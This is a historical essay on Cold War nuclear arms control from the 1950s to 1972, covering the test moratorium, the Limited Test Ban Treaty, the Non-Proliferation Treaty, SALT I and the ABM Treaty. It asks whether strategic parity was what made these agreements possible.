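Fallout gave a test ban the public support that the panel had lacked. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb at Bikini atoll exploded with a force of about 15 megatons, almost double the prediction. Its fallout gave radiation sickness to the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and to people on a nearby atoll. The UN General Assembly passed a dozen resolutions on testing.

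The U.S. Department of State's *Treaty Banning Nuclear Weapon Tests in the Atmosphere, in Outer Space* describes eight years of talks that began in May 1955, when the Soviet Union included an end to testing in its disarmament proposals. In October 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Eisenhower that a ban needed no international controls because other countries would detect any explosion. Eisenhower replied that they could be sure of detecting only the largest. Western governments also refused for several years to agree to a test ban without progress on other measures, such as ending production of explosive material for weapons.

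In the summer of 1958, experts from both blocs met in Geneva and designed a network of 170 to 180 control posts on land and ten on ships. Eisenhower then offered to stop testing for a year from 31 October while diplomats negotiated. The Soviet Union tested until 3 November and then stopped. For nearly three years the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union held no tests, although they had signed nothing and kept adding conditions to their promises. At the end of 1959 Eisenhower announced that the United States no longer felt bound but would give notice before resuming tests. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, said his country would not test if the Western powers did not.

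On 30 August 1961 the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it carried out 45 tests in 65 days. The United States resumed two weeks after the first Soviet test. According to the Office of the Historian's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official guide to the American documents, the Soviet negotiator Semyon Tsarapkin justified the resumption that autumn by saying that the United States was ahead in weapons development and the Soviet Union could not let it keep the advantage.

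This is weaker evidence for the parity argument than it looks. The weaker side broke the pause and said it did so to catch up, but Tsarapkin was defending an unpopular decision and needed a respectable excuse. France, an American ally, had also tested four times since February 1960, and the two superpowers were in the middle of a crisis over Berlin. In the stronger country, the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to resume testing too, because they thought the moratorium was delaying American weapons. The main objection to the parity argument is that the pause lasted as long as it did between two such unequal rivals, with no treaty to hold them to it.

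### Three inspections or seven

Underground tests were the main obstacle to a permanent ban. Distant instruments can pick up the debris from an explosion in the air, but a small underground explosion can look much like an earthquake on a seismograph. New American data showed that the methods the Geneva experts had recommended for telling the two apart worked less well than previously believed. The United States concluded that inspectors would have to visit the sites of suspicious tremors.

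The Soviet Union would allow no more than three inspections a year, and the American government eventually said it could accept seven. At one point Moscow thought the two sides had agreed. After two conversations with the American negotiator Arthur Dean, held without an interpreter, Soviet diplomats believed he would settle for two to four inspections, and in December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy to accept. Dean said he had mentioned eight to ten.

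A compromise on the number of inspections would not have been enough, because the two governments also disagreed about how large an area each team could search, who would serve on it and which tremors would justify a visit. Soviet and American scientists suggested using sealed automatic seismic stations, known as "black boxes". Kennedy's advisers replied that they would need many more than the two or three stations Khrushchev had mentioned, as well as inspections. When the final talks opened in July 1963, Khrushchev withdrew his earlier offer and refused all inspections.

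Soviet inferiority may have contributed to Soviet resistance to inspection, since a country with few long-range missiles has reason to hide how few it has. But Khrushchev's stated objection was to spying, and Stalin had objected to inspectors in much the same way before there were any such missiles to hide. Disagreement over inspection explains the failure of a full test ban better than inequality does.

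### The hotline and the Limited Test Ban Treaty

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. Khrushchev wrote in his memoirs, which Morriss quotes, that the missiles would have equalised the balance of power as well as protecting Cuba. He withdrew them under American pressure, and Morriss argues that this publicly confirmed Soviet inferiority. The crisis also frightened both leaders. In the letters that ended it, Khrushchev and Kennedy each said they wanted to return to arms control.

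The first agreement set up the hotline, a direct link between the two governments for use in emergencies. American and Soviet representatives signed it in Geneva on 20 June 1963. According to Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement (1963)*, the link ran over a transatlantic cable and a radio telegraph circuit. Kennedy (1963) called it a "limited but practical step forward". According to an official history reproduced in the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the United States of America and the Union* (2021), the United States used the hotline during the 1967 Arab–Israeli war to keep Moscow from misreading American fleet movements in the Mediterranean. A quick way to clear up misunderstandings helps the weaker side about as much as the stronger.

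The test ban took longer. In August 1962 the United States and Britain proposed a treaty that left out underground tests and so needed no inspectors. The Soviet delegate said his government would accept such a treaty only with a moratorium on underground tests while talks continued. The Americans saw this as an underground ban that nobody could verify. At the end of May 1963, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 34 American senators proposed a resolution in favour of a partial ban. On 2 July Khrushchev also endorsed one.

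American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July and finished within ten days. The United States gave up a clause permitting peaceful nuclear explosions, and in exchange the Soviet Union accepted one allowing withdrawal from the treaty. Gromyko, now the foreign minister, stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact. The three foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty on 5 August, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19 in September.

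The treaty banned all nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Underground tests remained legal as long as they sent no radioactive debris across the testing country's borders. Each side would rely on its own instruments to detect violations. The treaty did not stop anyone from building, deploying or using nuclear weapons. American agencies began preparing for more powerful underground tests in the month it was signed.

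The United States still had more than six times as many warheads as the Soviet Union, and about twelve times as many strategic ones. The nuclear balance also does little to explain why Moscow changed its mind, because Moscow had refused much the same treaty eleven months earlier and the American lead had hardly shrunk since.

The Cuban crisis is a better explanation, since it fell between the refusal and the acceptance. Fallout had worried the public for years, so it does not explain the timing, but it helps explain why the two governments banned the kinds of test that spread it. But according to a memorandum from April 1962, everyone at one meeting except Kennedy seemed to think radiation in milk was no real problem. The Soviet Union had also run large series of atmospheric tests in 1961 and 1962, and the United States had run one in 1962, so both gave up less by stopping in 1963 than they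 would have two years earlier.

Concern about China probably mattered too, though the evidence is mixed. The Soviet and Chinese parties were quarrelling openly by 1963, and Chinese leaders denounced the treaty as a plot to keep nuclear weapons in the hands of three countries. Morriss thinks there may have been some truth in this. But when Averell Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, arrived in Moscow with instructions to press the connection between a test ban and the spread of nuclear weapons, Khrushchev and Gromyko showed no interest. They may simply have been unwilling to discuss a Communist country with an American. Neither China nor France signed, and China tested its first bomb, in the atmosphere, in October 1964.

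The Nuclear Museum quotes the historian Richard Rhodes, who says the treaty did little to limit the superpowers' arms race but slowed the spread of the bomb by making tests much more expensive. It also reduced fallout, which benefited people everywhere without reducing the American lead.

### Johnson's proposal to freeze the missiles

Five months after the signing, Lyndon Johnson tried to limit the forces themselves. In a message to the disarmament conference in Geneva on 21 January 1964, he proposed exploring a verified freeze on the number and characteristics of long-range bombers and missiles, and of the systems meant to defend against them. The Soviet Union refused. Its delegates complained that this was inspection without disarmament, but a stronger reason was that a freeze would have preserved the Soviet inferiority that Khrushchev had risked so much in Cuba to escape.

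The Soviet Union's later buildup supports this reading. It more than quadrupled its strategic warheads by 1972, mostly by adding missiles that Johnson's freeze would have prohibited. But the freeze would also have required inspection, and a government that refused inspectors for a test ban would very likely have refused them at its missile factories, even if its arsenal had matched the American one. Both explanations for the refusal are good, and we cannot tell from the public exchanges alone which one accounts for it. Johnson proposed missile limits again when he met the Soviet premier at Glassboro, New Jersey, in 1967, and the SALT talks opened in 1969, when the Soviet Union had nearly caught up in missiles.

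The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union came closer to limiting their nuclear forces in April 1964, when each pledged to cut production of the fissionable material used in warheads. But they made these pledges separately, without a treaty, and kept all their existing weapons.

### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on 1 July 1968, mainly restricted countries that did not have the bomb. It allowed the five that had tested one before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) to keep their weapons, and every other member promised never to acquire any. As Baker (2023) explains in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, countries without nuclear weapons declare how much nuclear material they have and where it is, and international inspectors visit to confirm it. In return, the treaty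 promised these countries access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament, with no deadline.

This bargain was openly unequal. The states without nuclear weapons accepted permanent inferiority, which the Soviet Union would not do. Most of them gave up little, because they had no serious prospect of building a bomb, and each gained some assurance that its neighbours would not build one either. Some also had a superpower's protection. India stayed out because it wanted to keep the option of building a bomb. By Baker's count, all but ten countries have now promised by treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, and five of those ten are the recognised nuclear powers. Weaker states will evidently sign an unequal treaty if they were not already trying to become equal.

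The two superpowers were also unequal, but they largely agreed that other countries should not get nuclear weapons. Any new nuclear power would have weakened their influence and created another way for a war to start. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe their cooperation as collusion. The Soviet Union was especially anxious to keep the bomb out of West German hands. When Dean Rusk, the American secretary of state, began exploring an agreement in December 1962, Moscow answered that NATO's own arrangements contradicted the Americans' stated aim. Washington was then considering a NATO fleet armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several countries, including West Germany. The two sides made no serious progress until Washington dropped the idea.

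The 1963 test ban is better evidence of what very unequal rivals will sign than the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, because by 1968 the Soviet Union was catching up quickly. But Rusk's talks on the later treaty began when the American lead was still enormous, and a dispute over Germany, rather than over the size of the two arsenals, held them up.

### Side limits and force limits

The agreements and failures of this period fit a distinction between force limits and side limits. A force limit caps or cuts the weapons two rivals have for use against each other. A side limit restricts something else about nuclear weapons, such as how the rivals test them, where they put them or who else may have them.

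| Proposal | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb standstill, 1952 | Side limit, though it might have kept a whole class of weapon out of both forces | Washington never proposed it |
| Testing moratorium, 1958–1961 | Side limit, unsigned | Lasted nearly three years |
| Full test ban, 1958–1963 | Side limit | Failed over inspection |
| Hotline, 1963 | Confidence-building measure | Signed |
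| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Side limit | Signed |
| Freeze on delivery vehicles, 1964 | Force limit | Moscow refused |
| Outer Space Treaty, 1967 | Side limit: no nuclear weapons in orbit | Signed |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | Side limit | Signed |

Unequal rivals find it harder to agree on force limits. Suppose again that one in ten Soviet strategic warheads would have survived an American attack in 1963, and that about 30 would have reached the United States. A freeze would have held Soviet retaliation to roughly that number while American missiles became more accurate. Halving both forces would have preserved the ratio but cut Soviet retaliation to about 15 warheads. A common ceiling at the Soviet level of 608 would have required the United States to scrap almost 6,500 warheads and the Soviet Union none. One side or the other had a strong objection to each of these schemes,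 whereas a ban on atmospheric tests did not change any of these numbers.

Sorting the proposals into side limits and force limits is safer than using Pilat's label "peripheral", because anyone could have done it before knowing which proposals would succeed. Morriss himself cites the historian Lawrence Freedman, who considers the test ban the first serious arms control measure. If Freedman is right, the test ban refutes the claim that rivals sign serious agreements only when they are roughly equal. It does not refute the narrower claim that rivals need rough equality before they will limit their main forces.

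The evidence for this narrower claim is thin. It rests mostly on one proposal in 1964. The grand disarmament schemes of the period were largely propaganda, so their failure proves little. Limits on side issues could also fail even when they left the nuclear balance alone, as the full test ban did.

### Was the Soviet Union already strong enough?

A defender of the parity argument could reply that by 1963 the Soviet Union could destroy American cities, so the American lead no longer counted for much. Oppenheimer's panel had predicted in its final report of January 1953 that the Soviet Union would before long have "enough" bombs to do terrible damage, however many more the United States built. Morriss similarly writes that Moscow was acquiring a minimum deterrent in these years. Thirty hydrogen bombs on thirty cities would have been the worst disaster in American history, and Kennedy's conduct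 during the Cuban crisis suggests that he knew this.

The Soviet response to the freeze is hard to explain, though, if having enough bombs is the same as parity. The Soviet Union could do as much damage in January 1964 as it could when it signed the test ban the previous August. If its leaders had been satisfied with that, they could have accepted the existing numbers, at least in principle, and saved a lot of money. Instead they refused to discuss the numbers and kept building. They either cared about the gap for its own sake or doubted that they had enough.

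Soviet leaders had reason for doubt. A country that can destroy cities by firing first may still lack a second-strike capability, and Soviet long-range missiles in 1963 were few and vulnerable. If only one in fifty Soviet strategic warheads had survived an American attack, rather than one in ten, about six would have reached the United States. Nobody in Moscow could be certain which survival rate was closer to the truth. Building more missiles was the obvious way to guard against the lower rate, and a freeze would have prevented that.

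The objection is right, however, that the United States was never safe from Soviet retaliation when it signed these agreements. Fear of nuclear war was one of its main reasons for signing. The test ban shows that a country with several times its rival's weapons may accept a limit, but it is poor evidence about what a country would sign if its rival could not hurt it. The nearest nuclear example of that is 1946, when no other country had the bomb and the United States would give up its own only after every other country had submitted to control.

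## SALT I and the ABM Treaty, 1967–1972

When Johnson proposed a missile freeze in January 1964, the United States had about 600 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) and the Soviet Union had about 80. Moscow refused, but it signed a freeze in May 1972, by which time it had the larger ICBM force. This reversal is probably the best evidence that limits on the main nuclear forces need rough parity. But the Soviet Union was still far behind in warheads in 1972, and the stricter of the two agreements it signed that month dealt with missile defences, which neither country had in any quantity.

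### Glassboro

In 1967 Johnson worried mainly about a race in missile defences. The Soviet Union was building a system around Moscow, and Johnson, who was already paying for the Vietnam War and his social programmes, did not want to match it. But he feared that conservatives would punish him if he held back alone. Maurer (2018) explains in *The Purposes of Arms Control* that a deal with Moscow would have solved both problems.

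Johnson met the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a college in Glassboro, New Jersey, on 23 and 25 June 1967. *Paper Prepared by the Executive Secretary of the Department of State (Read)* compiles their exchanges on missiles. Kosygin told Johnson that missile defences were not the root of the trouble and that the unreasonable growth of offensive weapons caused far more tension. Over lunch Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defence, explained why defences would make the arms race worse. A photograph caption in the National Security Archive's *Strategic Stability during Middle Cold War* (2021) describes Kosygin as "bemused". Kosygin also said he was shocked by a speech in which McNamara had pointed out that offensive weapons cost less than defensive ones. He considered this a commercial way of looking at the problem.

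Kosygin rejected a limit that covered only defences. He said he would agree with McNamara if the Americans considered offensive and defensive weapons together, and Johnson and McNamara both replied that this was what they meant. Johnson then asked several times when and where the two sides could meet. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation* for 25 June, Kosygin answered that talk of cutting military budgets could only be academic while the Vietnam War went on, then turned to the Middle East, where Israel had just defeated Moscow's Arab allies.

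Kosygin's position fits the parity argument badly. An agreement that limited only defences would have suited a country trying to catch up, because it would have stopped the Americans from defending their cities while the Soviets kept building missiles. Yet Kosygin wanted the talks to cover offensive missiles as well. He may not have followed McNamara's reasoning, or he may have wanted to draw attention to the much larger American missile force, or he may have been stalling. His appeal to the Vietnam War looks like an excuse, since the Soviets agreed to talks a year later while it was still going on.

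### Did Soviet acceptance follow parity?

In 1968 the American government suggested announcing talks during the UN debate on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, Kosygin wrote on 21 June that his government attached "great importance" to restraint in strategic arms. The next day Johnson proposed announcing the talks on 1 July, when the treaty would open for signature, and Kosygin accepted on 27 June. *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (Nazarkin, 2021) traces the announcement back to consultations that began in 1964.

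In August Kosygin (1968) proposed that the talks open in Geneva on 30 September and cover both missile defences and the means of delivering strategic weapons. Before the two governments could announce the date, Soviet troops invaded Czechoslovakia, and the talks did not take place while Johnson was in office. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) opened in Helsinki on 17 November 1969, ten months after Richard Nixon became president.

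The ICBM counts below are year-end estimates from a Natural Resources Defense Council table posted by the Federation of American Scientists. The warhead ratio includes only warheads assigned to operational missiles and bombers. The twelve-to-one American lead of 1963 comes from a broader count.

| End of year | American ICBMs | Soviet ICBMs | American strategic warheads per Soviet one | Event during the year |
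|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 1,004 | 333 | 5.3 | |
| 1967 | 1,054 | 701 | 4.0 | Glassboro, June |
| 1968 | 1,054 | 909 | 3.3 | Moscow accepts talks, June |
| 1969 | 1,054 | 1,053 | 2.7 | Talks open, November |
| 1970 | 1,054 | 1,361 | 2.4 | Washington proposes low limits on defences, April |
| 1971 | 1,054 | 1,511 | 2.6 | |
| 1972 | 1,054 | 1,547 | 3.1 | Agreements signed, May |

When Moscow accepted talks, it had roughly three-quarters as many ICBMs as the United States, so it accepted before reaching parity even in the category where it was strongest. But an American government paper from about this time, now at the National Security Archive, forecast that the Soviet Union would equal the United States in ICBM launchers within the coming year. The Soviet Union had only begun to narrow the gap in submarine missiles, according to the October 1968 intelligence estimate in the Office of the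 Historian's *Soviet Strategic Attack Forces* (1968).

Some people connected parity with the talks at once. On the day of the announcement, Downs (1968) argued in *Moscow Sees Nuclear Parity*, a commentary for ABC, that the Soviet general staff would never have approved the talks from a weaker position. In the autumn of 1969, shortly before the talks opened, Time's *Arms Control* quoted Georgy Arbatov, a leading Soviet specialist on the United States, as saying that there was no longer a significant strategic gap and that this would make limits easier. But Arbatov was speaking in public and had a strong incentive to tell Americans that the Soviet buildup had been good for peace.

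The expectation of parity probably made Soviet leaders more comfortable with the idea of arms talks, but it does not explain why they agreed to them in June 1968 and not in June 1967. The Soviet Union more than doubled its ICBM force during 1967, and its leaders could already see parity coming at the Glassboro summit that June because they knew how many silos they were building. Something else, perhaps the completion of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, probably determined the timing.

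The buildup also changed American interests. An earlier *National Intelligence Estimate* (Office of the Historian) had predicted 400 to 700 operational Soviet ICBM launchers by mid-1970, but the Soviet Union passed 1,000 before the end of 1969. As with the atomic bomb, the Americans had expected to stay ahead longer than they did. A country losing its lead has good reason to want a freeze, though its rival has an incentive to wait a little before accepting one.

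### Why missile defence could drive an offensive race

McNamara's argument at Glassboro becomes clearer with numbers. Suppose Country A has 1,000 warheads, expects 200 to survive an attack by Country B, and believes it must be able to land 100 on B to deter it. If B has no defences, all 200 would reach it.

Then B builds a defence that can destroy 60 percent of incoming warheads. Only 80 of A's 200 survivors would get through, which is too few. If the same share of its warheads survives an attack, A needs 1,250 to land 100 and 2,500 to land 200, as it could before the defence. A also has to guess how well the defence will work. If it fears that B can stop 80 percent, it needs 2,500 warheads just to land 100.

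Suppose A plans for this worse case and builds up to 2,500 warheads, and B's defence turns out to stop only 30 percent. About 350 warheads would reach B, compared with 200 before B built any defence. A's new warheads would also threaten B's missiles in their silos, so B would probably build more missiles. Both countries would have spent a great deal of money, and B would be in more danger than before.

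McNamara had raised the issue of cost because the argument depends on it. If A can add a warhead for less than B pays to stop one, A can always overwhelm the defence. If defence were cheaper, B might win the race and A might give up. The argument is also weaker for a defence built against an accidental launch or China's small force, though A might worry that B would expand it later. A defence that protects only missile silos is less alarming than one that protects cities, because it helps B's missiles survive but does little to reduce the damage A could do to B's people.

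Both governments eventually accepted that missile defence and the offensive arms race were connected. The preamble to the ABM Treaty calls limits on missile defence "a substantial factor in curbing the race in strategic offensive arms" (The World and Japan Database, 1972).

### What the agreements limited

Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed both agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The ABM Treaty had no expiry date. It allowed each country two defended sites, one around its capital and one around a field of ICBM silos, with no more than 100 interceptors at each. The sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart.

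The location of the interceptors mattered as much as their number. If a tenth of the Soviet Union's 2,573 operational strategic warheads had survived an American attack in 1972, about 257 would have been left. Two hundred perfect interceptors could have stopped most of them. But interceptors around Washington and a missile field could not have protected Chicago. The Federation of American Scientists explains in its commentary on the treaty that each country left the other's retaliatory missiles able to get through its defenses.

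Other rules stopped the two countries from turning a small defence into a large one. They could not put defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. They could not build launchers that reloaded quickly, give an interceptor several independently guided warheads, or upgrade anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down ballistic missiles. New early-warning radars had to stand on a country's borders and face outwards, so that they would be of little use for guiding interceptors in the interior.

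The other agreement, usually called the Interim Agreement, was to last five years. It barred both countries from starting to build new fixed ICBM launchers after 1 July 1972, but let them finish those already under construction (*Interim Agreement*, 1972). The text gives no ICBM totals, but by the usual count it froze the United States at 1,054 launchers and the Soviet Union at 1,618, a figure that includes unfinished silos.

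Submarines had separate ceilings of 710 missile launchers on 44 modern submarines for the United States and 950 on 62 for the Soviet Union. But the United States could go above 656 launchers, and the Soviet Union above 740, only by scrapping an older launcher for each new one. According to the Aerospace Corporation, the United States would have to scrap 54 old ICBM launchers to reach 710. Each side's combined missile ceiling therefore stayed the same whatever mix it chose. An American statement in a document from NATO (1973) puts the combined ceiling at 1,710 for the United States and 2,359 for the Soviet Union.

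Each country would check on the other by "national technical means", meaning satellites and other sensors that work from outside the other's territory. Neither had to admit inspectors, which avoided the dispute over inspection that had helped defeat the Baruch Plan and the full test ban. Both promised not to interfere with each other's satellites or hide forbidden activity from them. A joint body, the Standing Consultative Commission, would discuss complaints.

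### Equal launchers, unequal warheads

The Interim Agreement's ceilings allowed the Soviet Union about 650 more missiles than the United States, which made it look as though the Soviet Union had won. But the agreement did not count bombers or limit how many warheads a missile could carry. The same Natural Resources Defense Council table shows how much these omissions mattered at the end of 1972.

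| Force | American launchers | American warheads | Soviet launchers | Soviet warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBMs | 1,054 | 1,644 | 1,547 | 1,547 |
| Submarine missiles | 656 | 2,384 | 503 | 458 |
| Bombers | 457 | 3,845 | 157 | 568 |
| Total | 2,167 | 7,873 | 2,207 | 2,573 |

The two countries had almost the same number of missiles and bombers, but the United States had three times as many warheads on them. Its lead in warheads shrank until 1970, then grew again because of MIRVs, so by this measure the two countries were moving away from parity when they signed. The first Minuteman III, an ICBM with up to three warheads, went on alert in August 1970, nine months after the talks opened. American submarines carried 656 missiles throughout, but the number of warheads on them rose from 656 to 2,384 in two years.

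Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, told Nixon in November 1969 that MIRVs were about 70 percent of the issue. The United States was ahead in the technology and unwilling to give it up. A ban would also have been hard to verify, since satellites could count silos but not the warheads on each missile. Inspections might not have solved this, because a Soviet negotiator told Nitze that a country could replace a missile's several warheads with a single one just before inspectors arrived.

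The agreement also left out "forward-based" forces, such as American fighter-bombers in Europe that could reach the Soviet Union. Moscow considered a bomb from Germany as bad as one from the United States, but the Americans counted only weapons able to travel between the two homelands as strategic. The Soviet delegation failed to get these forces included, but on 17 May it issued a statement claiming the right to build more submarines if America's NATO allies built more of theirs. Smith rejected it. The Americans made similar statements about mobile ICBMs and the definition of a "heavy" missile, two questions on which the Soviet delegation would not agree to their terms.

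Each government therefore judged the balance differently. Washington could point to its warheads and bombers, and Moscow to its more numerous and larger missiles. Rough parity between countries that have built different kinds of force probably looks like this in practice. Pietrzyk (1986), in *The Decline of Arms Control*, an undergraduate thesis at the University of Illinois, argues that uncertainty about the future makes reliable parity almost impossible to reach, because each side must plan for the worst. He is right that neither side was satisfied for long. But the two governments did not need to agree on who was ahead to reach a deal, so long as each thought the terms were good enough.

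### Maurer's argument

Maurer distinguishes three purposes of arms control. People who blame war on arms makers and military interests want disarmament. Those who blame it on weapons that reward striking first want stability. Those who blame it on aggressive states want advantage, meaning agreements that keep those states weaker than the rest. He argues that American policy on the ABM Treaty sought both stability and advantage, and that supporters of disarmament took up the treaty only later.

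The Nixon administration's hawks at first wanted more missile defence. Melvin Laird, the secretary of defence, and his deputy David Packard thought that American electronics, computers and precision manufacturing would eventually produce a far better system than the Soviet Union could build. In March 1969 Laird proposed Safeguard, a system with a dozen sites. The Senate split 50–50 on its first phase in August, and the vice president broke the tie.

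The vote convinced Laird and Packard that Congress would not pay for 12 sites any time soon. They then backed strict limits on missile defence to keep the Soviet Union from building a larger system than Congress would allow the United States. The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency already wanted such limits because they thought defences were destabilising. In April 1970 the two camps together produced an American proposal for one or two sites on each side. Soviet negotiators immediately accepted the idea of low limits.

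Laird and Packard soon regretted it. That summer's Senate debate suggested that Congress might fund more sites if they protected only missile fields in the Midwest. In 1971, at the Pentagon's insistence, American negotiators asked for four sites to the Soviet Union's one. They later came down to two for one, but the Soviet delegation still insisted on equal numbers. The Pentagon then suggested deploying thousands of short-range interceptors, several beside every American ICBM silo, while the Soviet Union kept only its Moscow site. Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, had by then concluded that the Soviets would accept only equality, and they turned the proposal down.

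The hawks got some of what they wanted. The treaty let the United States keep testing conventional defences and researching more exotic ones. It also let either country withdraw if its "supreme interests" were at stake, a right the United States used in 2002. Laird's side could see the treaty as a pause that would hold the Soviet Union back until Congress was more supportive of missile defence.

The claim that Washington used SALT to compete where it was strong is more convincing for the Interim Agreement than for the ABM Treaty, which restricted a technology the hawks considered an American strength. The United States had not added an ICBM launcher since 1967, so it gave up very little by agreeing to freeze launchers. It could still add warheads and improve accuracy, where it led. From the end of 1972 to the end of 1977, the year the Interim Agreement expired, the United States added about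 2,900 operational strategic warheads and the Soviet Union about 1,700.

Kissinger had hoped for something like this. In a May 1969 memo to Nixon, which Maurer quotes, he wrote that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Officials tend to tell a president that a deal will favour his country, so the memo does not prove that advantage was the main motive, and Maurer does not say it was. But if Maurer is even partly right, the 1972 agreements would partly be an example of the leading country accepting limits because they did not reduce its lead, which is a problem for the view that parity produced them.

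### Nitze's complaint

Nitze, who had opposed a hydrogen bomb standstill in 1952, represented the Pentagon on the American delegation. He thought the ABM Treaty was a modest improvement and the Interim Agreement a bad deal. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of Nitze, explains his reasons.

Nitze cared most about throw-weight, the total payload that a country's missiles can launch. The SS-9, the largest Soviet ICBM, was about 32 metres long, compared with 18 for Minuteman III. Once Soviet engineers caught up with the American lead in MIRVs, they could put more warheads on their larger missiles. The Soviet Union might then be able to destroy most American ICBMs in a first strike. Nitze thought Soviet leaders could benefit from this ability without intending to use it. If both governments knew such a strike was possible, he expected the American president to back down in the next crisis,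 as Khrushchev had over Cuba.

Nitze wanted one permanent agreement that would cut each side's force to 500 ICBMs, none larger than 50 cubic metres. He feared that a temporary freeze would persuade Americans that the arms race was over, and that Congress would then stop paying for the weapons the United States could trade, so the Soviet Union would only have to wait. He also resented Kissinger for settling important terms privately with the Soviet ambassador without the official delegation's knowledge. Nixon and Kissinger flew to the Moscow summit with the final terms still not agreed, which gave them a strong reason to concede something at the last minute.

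The American delegation failed to get the Soviet Union to sign a definition of a heavy missile, and in 1974 the Soviets began replacing their SS-11s with the SS-19, a missile more than 60 percent larger by volume. *SALT I Revisited* (1979), a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, cites this to argue that Moscow treated SALT as permission for a buildup it had already begun. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had given a more favorable account in 1972, when he told the Senate that the agreements had put brakes on Soviet missile deployment.

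It is hard to say how much the freeze slowed Soviet deployment. *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*, a history on the Atomic Archive website, says that the Soviet Union was deploying about 200 ICBMs a year during the talks, a rate that would have added another 1,000 over five more years. But by yearly counts, the Soviet force grew by 308 ICBMs in 1970, 150 in 1971 and only 36 in 1972. Soviet leaders may have slowed down because they expected an agreement, or because they had built nearly all the ICBMs they wanted.

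Nitze's fear of a first strike was also premature in 1972. According to the American statement in the NATO document, only some versions of the SS-9 were powerful and accurate enough to destroy hardened targets, and there were too few of them to threaten Minuteman seriously. Even if the United States had lost every ICBM, most of its missile submarines would have been safe at sea. If 60 percent of the submarines' 2,384 warheads had survived, it could still have launched about 1,400.

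Nitze answered that submarine missiles of the time were best suited to hitting cities, and that a president who used them that way would be inviting the Soviet Union to destroy American cities in return. He might prefer to give in. The disagreement is about whether leaders in a crisis care about the details of the nuclear balance or only about the certainty of disaster. McGeorge Bundy wrote in 1969 that no sane government would choose to start a nuclear war when retaliation was certain. His view seems more plausible for a deliberate attack, but it applies less to a leader who thinks the other side is about to fire, and nobody has tested either view in a war.

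A better objection to Nitze is that he helped rule out a remedy, a 1970 ban on MIRVs that would have limited the large Soviet missiles to one warhead each. He had favoured a ban earlier but turned against it by March 1970, because he doubted that anyone could verify it and because American plans had come to rely on MIRVs. According to the biography, he also never seriously considered that Soviet leaders who sought an advantage might be behaving just as the Americans did.

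### What made the agreements possible?

The Soviet refusal to accept four American missile defence sites for one Soviet site, or two for one, is the most direct evidence for the parity argument. That refusal led Nixon to give up on unequal terms. The Interim Agreement fits the argument less neatly, because it gave the Soviet Union the higher ceilings, which Washington accepted because of its lead in warheads and bombers. Both governments seem to have wanted a rough balance overall, but they insisted on matching numbers only in missile defence.

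Second-strike capability explains why the two sides limited missile defence better than parity does. Defences threatened a country's ability to retaliate, whichever side had more missiles. About 90 Soviet warheads would have survived an American attack in 1969 and reached the United States, compared with about 30 in 1963 on the same assumptions. Nixon had campaigned on restoring clear military superiority, but in office he settled for "sufficiency". Pietrzyk explains that this meant enough forces to retaliate, no temptation for Moscow to strike first, and no large gap in the damage each side could do.

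Whether Soviet leaders thought the same way is uncertain. Pietrzyk believes that Soviet doctrine aimed at winning a nuclear war, while other scholars, including David Holloway, think the leadership generally accepted mutual deterrence. American intelligence analysts had the same argument at the time. The CIA's *Soviet Strategic Force Development, 1960-72* reports that many analysts thought Moscow wanted overall supremacy, while the board that wrote the national estimates doubted that Moscow could realistically expect to achieve it. Signing the ABM Treaty is consistent with a belief in mutual deterrence, but also with a simple fear that American engineers would build the better defence.

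Missile defence was easy to give up because it was expensive and did not work well. The interceptors around Moscow carried nuclear warheads that would have devastated the edges of the city, and they could not have stopped a large attack. Few Americans in the suburbs would have welcomed nuclear interceptors, and MIRVs were making it cheaper to overwhelm any defence. Each country gave up a weapon it did not have and might never have wanted to pay for. In return, it gained protection against the other side's future defences, a prospect both governments evidently took seriously.

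The United States asked for such low limits because of Congress. If Congress had not nearly defeated Safeguard in 1969, the Pentagon would have held out for 12 sites, and the talks might have produced no agreement. Soviet ICBM strength played no part in this, except that a smaller Soviet force might have made Safeguard look even less necessary. The episode shows that a government may want an agreement because its own legislature has already decided not to compete.

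Cost also mattered to the Soviet government. Kosygin told Johnson at Glassboro that he was under great pressure to spend more on peaceful projects, and in October 1968 American analysts expected competition for Soviet resources to intensify, according to the Office of the Historian's *Soviet Strategic Air and Missile Defenses* (1968). But the Soviet Union added more than 600 ICBMs between accepting talks and signing SALT I, which suggests that it was not desperate to save money.

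Satellites made it possible for the United States and the Soviet Union to sign the agreements without requiring inspectors. In July 1968, less than three weeks after the announcement of talks, American intelligence agencies completed a 30-page estimate of how well they could monitor limits on Soviet strategic weapons. By the following year they were counting Soviet ICBMs mainly from satellite images. Many of the things the agreements limited, such as silos, submarines and radars, were large and hard to hide. Warheads were difficult to count, which helps explain why the agreements did not limit MIRVs. But they also left out bombers, which satellites can see on a runway. The two countries could limit only what they could verify, and they bargained over which of those weapons to include.

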